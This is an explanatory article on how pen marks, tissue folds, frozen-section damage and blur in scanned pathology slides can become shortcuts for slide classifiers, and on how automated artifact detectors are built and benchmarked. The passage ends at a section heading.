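# Pen marks, frozen sections, tissue folds and blur as shortcuts in histopathology classifiers

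## How a tissue slide is made and how a defect on it becomes a shortcut

Histopathology is the study of solid tissue under the microscope, and most cancer diagnoses depend on it. A doctor called a pathologist examines a stained slice of tissue, a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, on a glass slide. Many laboratories now scan the entire slide into a very large digital picture called a whole-slide image. Researchers train classifiers on these images to find tumour tissue, distinguish cancer subtypes or predict patients' outcomes.

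A scanned slide can show features that come from making, marking or scanning the slide rather than from the patient, such as pen strokes, folds, air bubbles, holes left by ice crystals and out-of-focus patches. These features are called preparation artifacts. If an artifact appears more often with one diagnosis than with another, a classifier can score well by relying on it and then fail on slides where the association no longer holds.

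The same thing has happened with other medical images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A tissue slide can carry many similar clues to its origin, because making a slide takes a long series of largely manual steps.

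### From surgery to scan

When a surgeon removes a lump from a breast, the instruments crush cells at its edge and electrosurgical heat burns them. Tissue starts to decay as soon as it loses its blood supply, so the laboratory fixes the lump in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and preserves its structure. Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, trace an artifact to nearly every step of the process. They report that poor fixation distorts the shape of the cells.

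A pathologist then examines the fixed tissue by eye and selects pieces to go under the microscope. Technicians remove the water from each piece with alcohol, clear the alcohol with xylene, soak the piece in melted paraffin wax and let the wax set into a block, which makes the tissue evenly stiff for cutting. A slice from this block is called a paraffin or FFPE (formalin-fixed, paraffin-embedded) section, and it is the routine preparation in diagnosis. The process shrinks the tissue somewhat and removes some of its fat, according to *Comparative Analysis of Histomorphological Quality and Quantitative Cell Assessment*. The College of American Pathologists' *Practical Tips to Assist Implementation of Whole Slide Imaging* (2025) warns that when the small cassette holding the pieces is overfilled, the crowded tissue cuts badly and an oversized section can stick out beyond the coverslip or the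 scanner's field.

The block next goes into a microtome, a precision slicer. The technician cuts sections 2 to 5 micrometres thick, floats them on warm water so that they spread flat, and lifts them onto glass. *Mastering the art of sectioning* (Abd El-Aziz, Sobh and colleagues, 2025) links the usual defects to their causes. An uneven cutting speed produces sections of uneven thickness, and in a thick one the nuclei overlap and detail disappears. Loose parts or an unsteady bench let the blade vibrate, which leaves fine parallel lines called chatter. A worn blade tears the tissue or draws streaks through it. A section that wrinkles and fails to flatten settles on the glass in more than one layer. Libre Pathology's online reference *Histology artifacts* describes a fold as a darker, sharply bounded line where the tissue architecture seems disrupted.

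Unstained slices are almost transparent, so the laboratory stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A technician or a machine then glues a thin piece of glass, the coverslip, over the tissue. If the glue (the mounting medium) is too thin, air gets in under the edges as the medium evaporates, leaving bubbles that look like rounded patches with a distinct rim. Too much medium blurs the view. Any tissue outside the coverslip looks dark, opaque and smeared.

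The scanner photographs the slide in squares or lines and joins the pieces, which can leave seams or bands. Tissue above or below the plane of focus appears blurred, and defects from cutting make this more likely. Rescaling the image cannot restore the lost detail. Blur is also hard to trace to one step, because the scanner's focusing and the mounting medium can both cause it, as Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) point out in *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*. Similarly, a dark spot may come from debris on the section, on the coverslip or in the scanner's light path.

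Paraffin processing takes about 16 hours, too long for a surgeon who needs an answer during the operation. The laboratory instead freezes the fresh tissue and cuts it in a cryostat, a microtome inside a cold chamber, with ice in place of wax. Making this frozen section takes about 5 minutes, but the ice damages the tissue. *Inner ear tissue preservation by rapid freezing* describes how, if the tissue freezes too slowly, ice crystals grow and pull water out of the surrounding cell material, leaving holes where the crystals were. Watery tissue such as brain is badly damaged. *Experimental study of different dehydration methods* reports blank areas in the slices and extra vacuoles, small empty spaces inside the cells, which make the structure hard to recognise.

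In *A Comparative Analysis of Optimal Cutting Temperature (OCT) Compound and Water*, Sharma, Somal and colleagues (2026) took tissue from 45 cancer operations and froze one piece of each in a commercial embedding compound and another in plain water. They cut both at 6 to 8 micrometres, thicker than a typical paraffin section. Only 2 of the 45 sections in the compound and 3 of the 45 in water were free of freezing artifacts. The others showed ice damage, holes in the nuclei, nuclei that had swollen in drying, folds or trapped air. The diagnosis from the frozen section still agreed with the final diagnosis in every case, so the damage evidently did not prevent pathologists from interpreting the tissue. For a classifier, the important difference between freezing and a fold or bubble is that freezing can alter the texture of the tissue nearly everywhere, while a fold or bubble covers only a small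 part of the slide.

### Ink on the specimen and ink on the glass

Two unrelated practices put ink into whole-slide images, one near the start of the process and one after its end.

Before the specimen is sliced, the pathologist paints its outer surface with dye, most commonly India ink, according to *Alteration of Tissue Marking Dyes Depends on Used Chromogen during Immunohistochemistry*. The dye survives processing and marks on the finished section where the surgeon cut. Pathologists use it to judge whether the whole tumour was removed, as *Recommendations on maximising the clinical value of tissue* explains for cancers of the bile ducts inside the liver. On a scan, the dye usually forms a thin coloured or black line along the edge of the tissue. However, *Imaging-Assisted Large-Format Breast Pathology* calls it relatively common for India ink to run into clefts in a breast specimen, where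 it mimics a margin. A heavy coat can also hide the structures underneath, as *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* illustrates.

Pen marks are added after the slide is finished, and many of them are made for genetic testing. A test for tumour mutations works best on a sample with little normal tissue, so a pathologist outlines the tumour on the stained, coverslipped slide. A technician then traces the outline onto the back of a neighbouring slide without a coverslip and scrapes off the tissue inside it. *A mill based instrument and software system for dissecting slide-mounted tissue* describes this as one of the most commonly used clinical techniques, and *Translational AI and Deep Learning in Diagnostic Pathology* lists lung cancer, colorectal cancer and melanoma as diseases where mutation testing is routine. In *Comparing nodal versus bony metastatic spread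 using tumour phylogenies*, a prostate cancer study, the researchers drew the tumour boundaries on the coverslips with felt-tip pen. The ink lies on top of the glass, can cross both tissue and empty background, and appears in the whole-slide image unless someone wipes it off before the scan.

Software can mistake margin ink for pen marks. Borrecho and colleagues ran an existing artifact detector on 544 biopsy slides with no pen marks, and some of its false alarms for pen fell on India ink at surgical margins and on cauterised tissue. The difference matters because a pen outline shows where a pathologist thinks the tumour is, whereas margin ink shows roughly that someone wanted to check the specimen's edges. Margin ink could still correlate with diagnosis in a dataset whose tumours come from large operations and whose benign tissue comes from small biopsies.

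### One label for a hundred thousand tiles

A large slide at 40-fold magnification can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, far more than a neural network can process at once, so software cuts the image into small squares called tiles (or patches in some papers). *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) uses tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. At that size, a slide of these dimensions would yield about 150,000 tiles if tissue covered all of it. Standard tiling methods often leave out diagnostically important tissue or let in folds, blur and pen marks (Jabar, 2024).

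The diagnosis usually applies to the whole slide. Having pathologists outline the tumour on every training slide is slow and expensive, so many projects use only slide-level labels. The crudest way to use them is to copy the slide's label onto each tile. A tile from a cancer slide that shows only green ink on bare glass then enters training as an example of cancer. Lu and colleagues call such labels noisy and consider the approach unsuitable where tumour fills only a small part of the slide. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, add that copying labels this way exposes models to structured nuisance variation.

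Multiple-instance learning is the more careful alternative. It treats the slide as a bag of K tiles with a single label Y, which is 1 for, say, tumour and 0 for no tumour. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, assume that each tile k also has a label y_k of its own, which nobody ever observes. Y is 0 if every y_k is 0, and Y is 1 if at least one y_k is 1. Their model works in three stages. A neural network turns each tile into a short list of M numbers, the vector h_k. A pooling step merges all these vectors into one vector z for the slide. A final classifier turns z into a probability that Y is 1. The pooling step is a weighted average:

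z = Σ a_k h_k

The sum runs over all tiles from k = 1 to K. The attention weight a_k is the share, between 0 and 1, that tile k receives, and the weights of a slide add up to 1. The model computes them from the tiles themselves:

a_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), where s_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k)

Here s_k is the raw score of tile k, the sum in the denominator runs over all tiles j of the slide, V is a matrix and w a vector, both learned in training, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The exponential makes the weights very uneven. If 50 of a slide's 10,000 tiles show ink and each ink tile has a raw score 6 points above that of the rest, its weight is exp(6), or about 403, times as large. The ink tiles together then receive 50 × 403 / (50 × 403 + 9,950), or about 67% of the attention, although they make up only 0.5% of the tiles.

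Nothing in this arrangement checks what a tile shows. In the simplest version of the final classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of z and converts it into a probability p, each training step shifts the classifier's weights in proportion to

(Y − p) z = Σ (Y − p) a_k h_k

Every tile thus contributes its own vector, multiplied by the error on the slide's label and by the tile's attention weight. The unknown y_k does not appear in this product, so a tile of ink or glass inherits the slide's diagnosis even here. Slides without tumour offer some protection. Their label implies that none of their tiles is positive, so inked benign slides would train the model not to associate ink with tumour. If pathologists marked only the tumour slides, the training set has no inked benign slides to provide this correction.

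Some designs can amplify the effect. CLAM, the method of Lu and colleagues, takes the tiles with the highest and lowest attention in each slide and trains the model to place them in separate clusters, treating the high-attention tiles as evidence for the slide's class. If ink tiles receive the highest attention, the method in effect labels them as tumour. Parreño Centeno and colleagues stress that attention identifies regions that are informative for the label and does not measure image quality. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) makes the same point about blur, since a blurred tile enters the bag with nothing to distinguish it from a diagnostic one.

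### Shortcut and degradation

Artifacts can hurt a classifier in two ways, which call for different tests and remedies. One is by acting as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no dependable link to the disease. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A test set drawn at random from the same pool as the training data could not have revealed this, since location and shape both give the right answers there.

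Degradation is the loss of accuracy that occurs when an artifact hides or distorts tissue, whether or not the artifact correlates with the label. A blurred region in which nuclei have lost their outlines is hard to classify even if blur is equally common in benign and malignant slides. *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines* (Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues, 2024) observes that pathologists usually ignore such areas, while developers have mostly trained and tested their models on clean, hand-picked regions. Dammak and colleagues mention that a pathologist who cannot read a slide can usually order a new section from the block, but an algorithm has to work with the scan it gets.

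The same artifact can both degrade an image and act as a shortcut. A thick pen stroke across a tumour hides cells, and a model may also learn to treat ink as a sign of tumour if its training data had ink mainly on tumour slides. Degradation lowers accuracy on slides with the artifact, whereas a shortcut raises it as long as the correlation lasts. The shortcut also causes the model to miss unmarked tumours and call marked benign tissue malignant.

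### Four conditions for a shortcut

An artifact has to meet four conditions before it can act as a shortcut.

1. It correlates with the label in the training data. Pen marks differ from most other artifacts in this respect. Lucassen, Blokx and Veta (2024), in *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images*, point out that air bubbles and dust land in random places, whereas most pen marks sit close to tissue of diagnostic importance, because that is what pathologists draw them for. Random placement within a slide is no guarantee across hospitals, however. If one hospital leaves more bubbles than the others and also supplies most of the tumour slides, bubbles go together with tumour after all.

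2. It is visible to the model, meaning that it changes the vector h_k of some tile. Magnification matters here, since fine chatter lines can disappear in a coarse image. So does the way the model handles the tiles. Multiple-instance learning of the kind described above ignores their order and position, so a ring of ink around a tumour does not exist for the model as a ring. The colour and texture of the ink inside single tiles do.

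3. It survives preprocessing. Most pipelines first run a tissue detector, which discards empty glass by brightness or colour. According to Parreño Centeno and colleagues, such rules cannot reliably separate readable tissue from tissue with folds, blur or pen marks. Ink beside the tissue may drop out at this stage, then, while ink across the tissue will often get through.

4. It is missing or differently distributed when the model goes into use. If it were not, the model would go on scoring well, although in the case of pen marks it would merely be repeating a judgement that a pathologist had already made. The slides that Borrecho and colleagues examined show how easily the change comes about. Their laboratory, in the Portuguese city of Coimbra, scans its biopsies before any pathologist has looked at them, so no slide carries pen. A classifier that learned from an archive of marked slides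 would meet none of its familiar ink there.

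## Finding pen marks, folds, bubbles and blur automatically

Checking whether an artifact correlates with the diagnosis requires knowing which slides contain it. Archives hold thousands of slides, so software has to find the affected ones. Methods range from a single brightness cutoff to neural networks that have processed 100 million tiles. Any artifact the chosen method misses will be absent from every later count.

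### Brightness cutoffs and colour rules

Most pipelines first run a tissue detector, usually on a small thumbnail of the slide. Glass is bright and almost colourless, while stained tissue is darker and coloured, so a single cutoff can separate them. Otsu's method (1979) tries every brightness cutoff and keeps the one that leaves the least variation in brightness within the two groups of pixels. Many pipelines apply the same method to saturation, the strength of a pixel's colour.

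Ink is dark and strongly coloured, so it falls on the tissue side of the cutoff. Folds do too, because two layers of stained tissue absorb more light than one. Marks on bare glass can also be mistaken for tissue. Parreño Centeno and colleagues checked the regions accepted by the tissue-detection step of CLAM, the multiple-instance method described earlier, on 244 lymph-node slides and found scanner marks outside the tissue on 27 of them.

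Rules written for particular pen colours do somewhat better. Maleki, Afshari and colleagues (2020), in *Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning*, estimate that about 12% of the slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour slides and molecular data from many hospitals, carry pen. They give three reasons why colour rules fail. Red or pink ink resembles the stain. The marks can be letters, arrows, dots or rings, so shape is no guide. And the ink may be faint or thick, over tissue or over glass, which changes its apparent colour. They measured the failure with the Dice score, the overlap between a predicted region A and a reference region B:

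Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 0 when the regions do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. Some papers call it the F1 score, which is equivalent for pixels. A published set of colour rules reached 0.73, and the best of six neural networks reached 0.95. The networks learned from 4,305 tiles at 1× magnification, taken from fewer than 90 slides. However, Maleki and colleagues split the data by tile, not by slide, so pieces of the same pen stroke could be in both the training and test sets. The best network would probably score below 0.95 on a new archive.

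Saturation cutoffs also discard real tissue. Fat leaves only thin, pale outlines on a slide, and Lucassen and colleagues state that the traditional methods cannot segment it. Parreño Centeno and colleagues cite an experiment by Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) in which a saturation rule removed fat and the lung's thin-walled air sacs from the training tiles of an artifact detector, which contributed to false alarms on normal tissue.

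Tissue masks can also remove blurred tissue. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, the mask kept any pixel with high saturation or low brightness. Even this fairly generous rule removed 41.4% of the area that annotators had marked as out of focus, against 2.6% of the area marked as air bubble. Blur weakens colour and raises brightness, so badly blurred tissue fails both criteria. The detector in that experiment found 89% of the marked blur inside the mask but only 53% of all the marked blur. Applying such a mask before counting blurred tiles would undercount blur most on the slides with the worst blur.

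### Hand-designed image metrics

HistoQC, an open-source tool that Janowczyk and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the single cutoff with many hand-designed measurements of a slide, such as staining intensity and colour variation, and flags slides that differ from the rest of the collection. It is useful for checking whether one hospital's slides look different from another's, but less suited to locating artifacts within a slide. Maleki and colleagues consider its precision too low to avoid losing useful tissue.

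Patil, Diwakar and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Quality Control of Whole Slide Pathology Images with Human-in-the-loop Training*, outlined the usable tissue on 93 TCGA slides of breast, lung, kidney and prostate and compared HistoQC and their own tool, HistoROI, against the outlines. HistoROI had the higher Dice score on 65 slides. It is a small network that sorts tiles at 10× magnification into six classes, and it was trained on about 2.2 million tiles from 50 breast slides. Software grouped each slide's tiles into 32 clusters, and a person labeled each cluster after looking at 25 samples, which took about 15 minutes per slide. HistoROI puts all artifacts in one class, so its output does not distinguish a pen mark from a fold. This limits its use for checking shortcuts, because the two may correlate with the diagnosis in different ways.

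Simple measurements are enough to detect some artifacts. In *HistoART*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2025) fed measurements of texture, colour and spatial frequency to a conventional classifier. One group of measurements is based on how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side. Blur changes these counts because it makes neighbouring pixels nearly equal, whereas in a sharp tile many differ strongly where dark nuclei meet pale surroundings. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random artifact tile above a random clean one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.9997 for blur and 0.9998 for pen marks. For air bubbles it was 0.910, and at the default cutoff the classifier missed almost half of the bubble tiles.

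### Networks that label every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel. The common U-Net design shrinks the image in steps, so that each remaining value summarises a wider area, and then enlarges it again while adding back the fine detail saved at each step. It learns from hand-drawn masks of the artifacts.

SlideSegmenter, a tool by Lucassen and colleagues, marks tissue and pen. They trained it on 140 of 200 slides of skin biopsies and excisions from one hospital in Utrecht; 36 of the 200 had pen marks. The network works at 1.25×, where a pixel covers about 8 micrometres, roughly the width of a nucleus. To add examples of ink, they cut pen marks out of the training slides and pasted altered copies in random places. On 40 test slides the Dice score was 0.981 for tissue and 0.912 for pen, but only 8 of these slides had pen. On the other 32 the network wrongly marked ink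 eight times. Five of these false alarms covered only about a hundred pixels. The other three were clear mistakes, in which it marked a large dust particle, a printed symbol and a thick horny layer of skin. SlideSegmenter keeps fat, apart from some small areas. It has no class for folds, bubbles or blur, and at its resolution a slight loss of focus would hardly show.

GrandQC, which Weng and colleagues published in 2024, detects more types of artifact. *Reliable Benchmarking* calls it the reference example of supervised artifact detection. GrandQC was trained on 420 densely annotated slides. One network finds the tissue, with a Dice score of 0.957, and another sorts the pixels into seven classes: clean tissue, background, fold, pen, out of focus, air bubble or slide edge, and dark spot or foreign object. There are versions for 5×, 7× and 10× magnification. The Dice score for dark spots is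 0.53 at 10× and 0.33 at 7×. Weng and colleagues used the 7× version to make the masks they released for TCGA, which appear to leave out frozen sections.

Parreño Centeno and colleagues published the newest of these networks in November 2026. Their dataset, PathQC-3C, contains 1,661 regions from 1,194 slides in 32 cancer and tissue categories. Each region measures 6,000 by 6,000 pixels at 20×, and every pixel is labelled as tissue, background or artefact. Artefacts include folds, pen, blur, bubbles, scanner dust, knife marks, margin dye, formalin pigment, stray tissue fragments, and staining and mounting defects. They trained a network, the predictor, to reproduce these labels. A separate program, TileNet, adds up the pixels of each class in each tile and applies a rule that the user sets, such as keeping tiles with at most 1% artefact and at least 50% tissue.

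During development the predictor reached a Dice score of about 0.97 for tissue and 0.76 for artifact. Parreño Centeno and colleagues then tested it on three held-out groups of slides: TCGA slides from source sites that also supplied training slides, TCGA slides from other sites, and 50 slides from a separate archive. The artifact Dice score fell to between 0.41 and 0.46. Part of the drop comes from a change in how they computed the score. In development they pooled the pixels of many crops into one score, so large artifacts dominated. In the held-out test they averaged the scores of individual regions, so a region with one small, badly outlined artifact counted as much as a region that was half artifact. The average over all three classes was 0.73 to 0.77, which suggests that the scores for tissue and background remained near 0.9.

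GrandQC did much worse on the same regions, with an artefact Dice lower by 0.24 to 0.29. This comparison favours the newer tool because GrandQC has no class for knife marks, margin dye or formalin pigment, and nobody retrained it for the new definition of artefact.

### How poor outlines can give good decisions

Parreño Centeno and colleagues applied the rule of at most 1% artefact and at least 50% tissue to tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The predictor's masks led to the same decision as the reference masks for 93.9%, 92.6% and 88.8% of tiles in the three groups, although their artefact Dice of 0.41 to 0.46 seems too low for practical use. Both results can hold for three reasons.

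Deciding whether to reject a tile requires only a rough estimate of the artifact's size. Suppose a fold covers 20,000 of a tile's 262,144 pixels, and the predictor marks 12,000 pixels, of which 8,000 lie on the fold. The Dice score is only 2 × 8,000 / (20,000 + 12,000) = 0.5. But the predicted artifact share is 4.6% and the true share is 7.6%, both above the 1% limit, so the rule rejects the tile either way.

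The two figures also cover different material. Parreño Centeno and colleagues averaged the artefact Dice only over regions that contain artefact, whereas the tile comparison includes every fully annotated tile. In the reference masks, 69% to 73% of those tiles had no artefact, and many of them are easy to get right.

The tissue criterion hides some of the predictor's errors, because it rejects tiles that are mostly glass regardless of how much artifact the predictor finds. With the 1% artifact limit alone, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tiles that should be rejected and on tiles that should be kept) was 0.87, 0.78 and 0.83 in the three groups. Adding the tissue criterion raised it to 0.94, 0.91 and 0.87.

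The remaining errors are not spread evenly. Parreño Centeno and colleagues counted the tiles in which the reference showed more than 5% artifact and the predictor at most 1%. Five regions accounted for 55% of these tiles in the first group, 64% in the second and 81% in the third. If such difficult regions came mainly from one hospital, filtering would remove other hospitals' artifacts but leave that hospital's in the data, which could create a correlation between artifacts and hospital that a classifier could use as a shortcut.

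The single artefact class also causes the predictor to label some scanner marks as background. Of 36 scanner marks that reviewers had identified with high confidence on the lymph-node slides, the predictor assigned 21 mainly to background and 15 mainly to artefact. A rule that drops only tiles with artefact would miss many of the 21, so a limit on background is also needed.

### Whether an artifact is there and whether it matters

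Because the masks depend on judgement, Parreño Centeno and colleagues had a pathologist from another institution check them. The pathologist, who was blinded to the masks and the predictions, reviewed 100 crops of 512 by 512 pixels from the separate archive. The masks marked 22 crops as artifact-free and 78 as containing an artifact, and the pathologist agreed on all 100. This was an easy test because artifacts covered at least about 5% of every artifact-positive crop, so it did not measure agreement on small specks or faint ink.

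The pathologist also judged whether each crop was usable, calling 43 usable, 45 unusable and 12 uncertain. Agreement here was much weaker. The rule of keeping crops with at most 1% artifact and at least 50% tissue, applied to the reference masks, matched the pathologist on 73.9% of the 88 definite cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47. The rule discarded 22 of the 43 usable crops, 21 of which had artifact on 5% to 10% of their area, and kept only one of the 45 unusable ones. Applied to the predictor's masks, the rule had the same total agreement but discarded 18 usable crops and kept 5 unusable ones.

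The percentages come from one pathologist and a deliberately balanced sample, so they would not carry over to routine slides. The disagreement is still plausible. A pathologist can read the nuclei beside a small fold and call the crop usable, but a classifier could still use the fold as a shortcut. The stricter rule may therefore suit a search for shortcuts, although it would discard good tissue in a filter meant only to remove unreadable tiles.

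### Detectors built on foundation models

A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on unlabelled tiles to turn any tile into a vector, called an embedding, like the h_k of multiple-instance learning. Similar-looking tiles get similar embeddings. UNI, one of the most widely used of these models, was trained on more than 100 million tiles from 100,000 slides. Ink and blur look different from tissue, so their embeddings should differ too, and a detector built on these embeddings should need relatively few labelled examples or none.

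For HistoART's main detector, Kahaki and colleagues retrained only the last two blocks of UNI. They trained it on 34,408 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels from 35 slides and tested it on 10,258 tiles from 10 other slides. The artifact classes are folds, blur, air bubbles, pen, blood and tissue damage. The detector separated artifacts from clean tissue with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.977 for a conventional network and 0.940 for a detector based on hand-designed measurements. Its AUROC for folds alone was 0.998. It did worst on tissue damage, missing 13% of the damaged tiles.

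These near-perfect scores depend on the composition of the test set, which had only 965 clean tiles. The published precision (the share of flagged tiles that show an artifact) is 0.990 and the recall (the share of artifact tiles that the detector flags) is 0.982, which implies that the detector flagged about 90 of the clean tiles, almost one in ten. In an archive where 10% of tiles show artifacts, the same error rates would mean that nearly half of the flagged tiles were clean. The fold score is based on 131 tiles from at most ten slides.

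Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026), in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far from the Tree*, tested HistoART on slides it had not been developed on, together with GrandQC and a new method of their own, Artefact Prototype Learning. Their method needs no labels. It pools the embeddings of all tiles in a collection and looks for unusual ones by three criteria: the angle between a tile's embedding and the average direction, the average angle to its 20 nearest neighbours, and its distance from the centre relative to the spread of the data. Tiles in the top 1% on at least two criteria become candidates. The method groups the candidates and averages each group into an artifact prototype a_k. In the same way it forms eight tissue prototypes t_l from ordinary tiles. Every tile with embedding x then gets a margin

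m = max_k cos(x, a_k) − max_l cos(x, t_l)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is larger the more similar they are. A margin above 0.1 provisionally marks the tile as artifact and one below 0.02 as tissue. A simple classifier trained on these provisional labels gives the final probability.

Agasi and colleagues fitted the method to ovarian cancer slides from Edinburgh, with tiles of 256 by 256 pixels at 20×, and annotated 15 further slides by hand for the test. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as well as the AUROC. AUPRC is the more demanding measure when artifacts are rare, because it falls when clean tiles crowd in among the flagged ones. Its chance level is the share of artifact tiles. HistoART's AUROC dropped to 0.91, with an AUPRC of 0.69. The new method scored 0.90 and 0.75, and GrandQC only 0.66 and 0.25. The differences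 between artifact types were large:

| Artifact (AUPRC) | GrandQC | HistoART | Artefact Prototype Learning | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| Dark spot | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.030 |
| Pen mark | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| Fold | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Blood | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Slide edge | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.002 |

HistoART detected folds almost perfectly on its own test set. On the Edinburgh slides it did much better than chance but was far from reliable. Its AUPRC of 0.29 means that a user would have to sort through many clean tiles to find most of the folds. The drop is partly because folds are rare in these slides. Artefact Prototype Learning is close to useless for folds, perhaps because its encoder represents folded tissue much like other tissue. Each tool also had a typical false alarm. HistoART flagged fat, Artefact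 Prototype Learning flagged dead tumour tissue, and GrandQC often marked too large an area as out of focus.

The label-free method transfers poorly to new slide collections. On TCGA slides from 11 sites, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 after refitting and 0.75 when Agasi and colleagues applied the Edinburgh version without refitting. HistoART scored 0.92 on the same slides. The label-free method also depends on artifacts being rare in the collection. Pen marks meet this condition because they cover few tiles even on a marked slide. The method would probably fail on artifacts that affect whole slides, such as sections that one laboratory always cuts too thick, and these are likely shortcuts.

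### What a benchmark can hide

GrandQC appears to work very well on other slides. *Reliable Benchmarking*, a reproducibility study from August 2026, reports that GrandQC detected 98% of the annotated pen area, 97% of the bubbles, 96% of the blur and 82% of the folds on TCGA slides, with a precision of 62%. The gap between these results and the Edinburgh results may be partly due to differences in cancer type, scanner and the definition of a positive tile. The benchmark may also account for part of the gap, which the study examines in detail.

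The study rebuilt a published detector based on a diffusion model, a generative model that adds noise to a tile and then restores it. Because the model learned from clean tissue, it restores clean tissue well and artifacts badly, so a large restoration error signals an artifact. The original publication reported an F1 score of 0.784 for its detector and 0.762 for GrandQC. Both figures come from AIRAQC, a set of 50 annotated TCGA slides that another group had released as the test set for its own detector. The original publication split these slides again, using 16 for training and 24 for testing. Its detector therefore learned from slides marked by the same annotators as the test slides, an advantage GrandQC did not have.

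In the reference masks, annotators also often left pen ink outside the tissue unmarked. Correct detections of this ink therefore count as false positives, so the benchmark understates the precision of every tool, especially those that are good at finding ink.

In addition, the test set is much smaller than it looks. Four of the 24 slides contain 70% of the annotated area that entered the scores. A standard formula converts such an uneven set into the number of equally informative slides:

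n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the annotated area on slide i. The result is 6.2. If one redrew the test slides at random, the rebuilt detector's F1 score of 0.69 could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.47 and 0.84. The rebuilt detector scored below GrandQC's 0.755, which reverses the published order, but the difference between them is also within the range of chance. Even the treatment of one class decides the outcome. AIRAQC does not score dark spots, and if GrandQC's dark-spot detections do not count, its score falls to 0.691 and the two tools are level.

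Scores for single artifact types are even less stable. The air-bubble result comes from two slides, and its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.950. Size also complicates the comparison, because blurred areas and pen marks can be huge, while folds and bubbles are small and therefore harder to find. Among marked objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels, the rebuilt detector recovered 78% of the blurred area, 54% of the pen, 39% of the folds and none of the bubbles. Researchers who want to count artifacts by hospital would do better to annotate a few dozen slides from each hospital and measure what their chosen detector misses there than to rely on a published ranking.

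### Computing cost

These tools need modest computing resources. The predictor of Parreño Centeno and colleagues takes 48 milliseconds to process two crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels on a data-centre graphics processor, excluding the time to read the slide. A slide of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels at 40× yields about 2,400 such crops at 20×, which take just under a minute, or 16 hours for a thousand slides. Skipping empty glass shortens this. A second version, which reads each crop at both 10× and 20×, took 65 milliseconds. It outlined artifacts somewhat better on average in development, but its results varied more between training runs and were no better than the first version's on the separate archive.

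Lower magnification saves far more computation, because an image at 1.25× has 256 times fewer pixels than the same image at 20×. This makes SlideSegmenter fast enough to run on every slide as a first search for pen. Maleki and colleagues' best ink network took 0.035 seconds, against 0.019 for the colour rules, so there is little reason to prefer the rules for finding pen. Artefact Prototype Learning runs on an ordinary processor once the embeddings exist. A project that trains a multiple-instance classifier on UNI embeddings has already computed them, so searching for blur and dark spots adds almost no computation.

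## Checking whether the artifacts follow the diagnosis or the hospital

The detectors turn each slide into a few numbers, such as the share of its tiles with pen, folds, bubbles or blur. The next step is to compare these numbers with the slide's recorded diagnosis, hospital of origin, scanner and year.

Each artifact needs a cutoff above which a slide counts as affected, such as pen on at least 1% of its tiles. An analyst can then count affected and unaffected slides for each diagnosis across the whole collection, within each hospital, and within each scanner and year where there are enough slides. The training and test data need the same counts separately. A table of diagnoses by hospital, leaving artifacts aside, is also useful because it shows how much a model could gain just by recognising the hospital. Where patients have several slides, the counts should be of patients, because slides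 from the same patient are not independent observations.

### What a prevalence figure can and cannot show

Maleki and colleagues (2020) estimated a figure of 12% for TCGA, while Venkatesh, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of Marker Occluded Hematoxylin and Eosin Stained Whole Slide Histology Images*, found ink on 305 of 1,100 melanoma slides (28%) from a single collection. The marks traced the tumour border in black on 250 slides, green on 50 and blue on 5. On 170 of them, the ink was dense enough to hide the tissue underneath. The Coimbra biopsies, which were scanned before diagnosis, had no pen marks.

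Prevalence limits how far ink alone can take a classifier. If half the slides are tumour and half are normal, the rule "ink means tumour, no ink means normal" has an accuracy of

1/2 + (p_T − p_N) / 2

where p_T is the share of tumour slides with ink and p_N the share of normal slides with ink. If 12% of a balanced collection has ink, all of it on tumour slides, then p_T is 24% and the rule is right 62% of the time. At 28% the limit is 78%.

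Prevalence alone does not show how close a collection comes to that limit, because it does not identify which slides carry the ink. The melanoma collection has no benign slides. If a project added benign moles from a laboratory that never marks its slides, every inked slide would be a melanoma. The 12% average for TCGA likewise does not show whether the rate differs between the hospitals that supplied the slides.

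### Two invented hospitals

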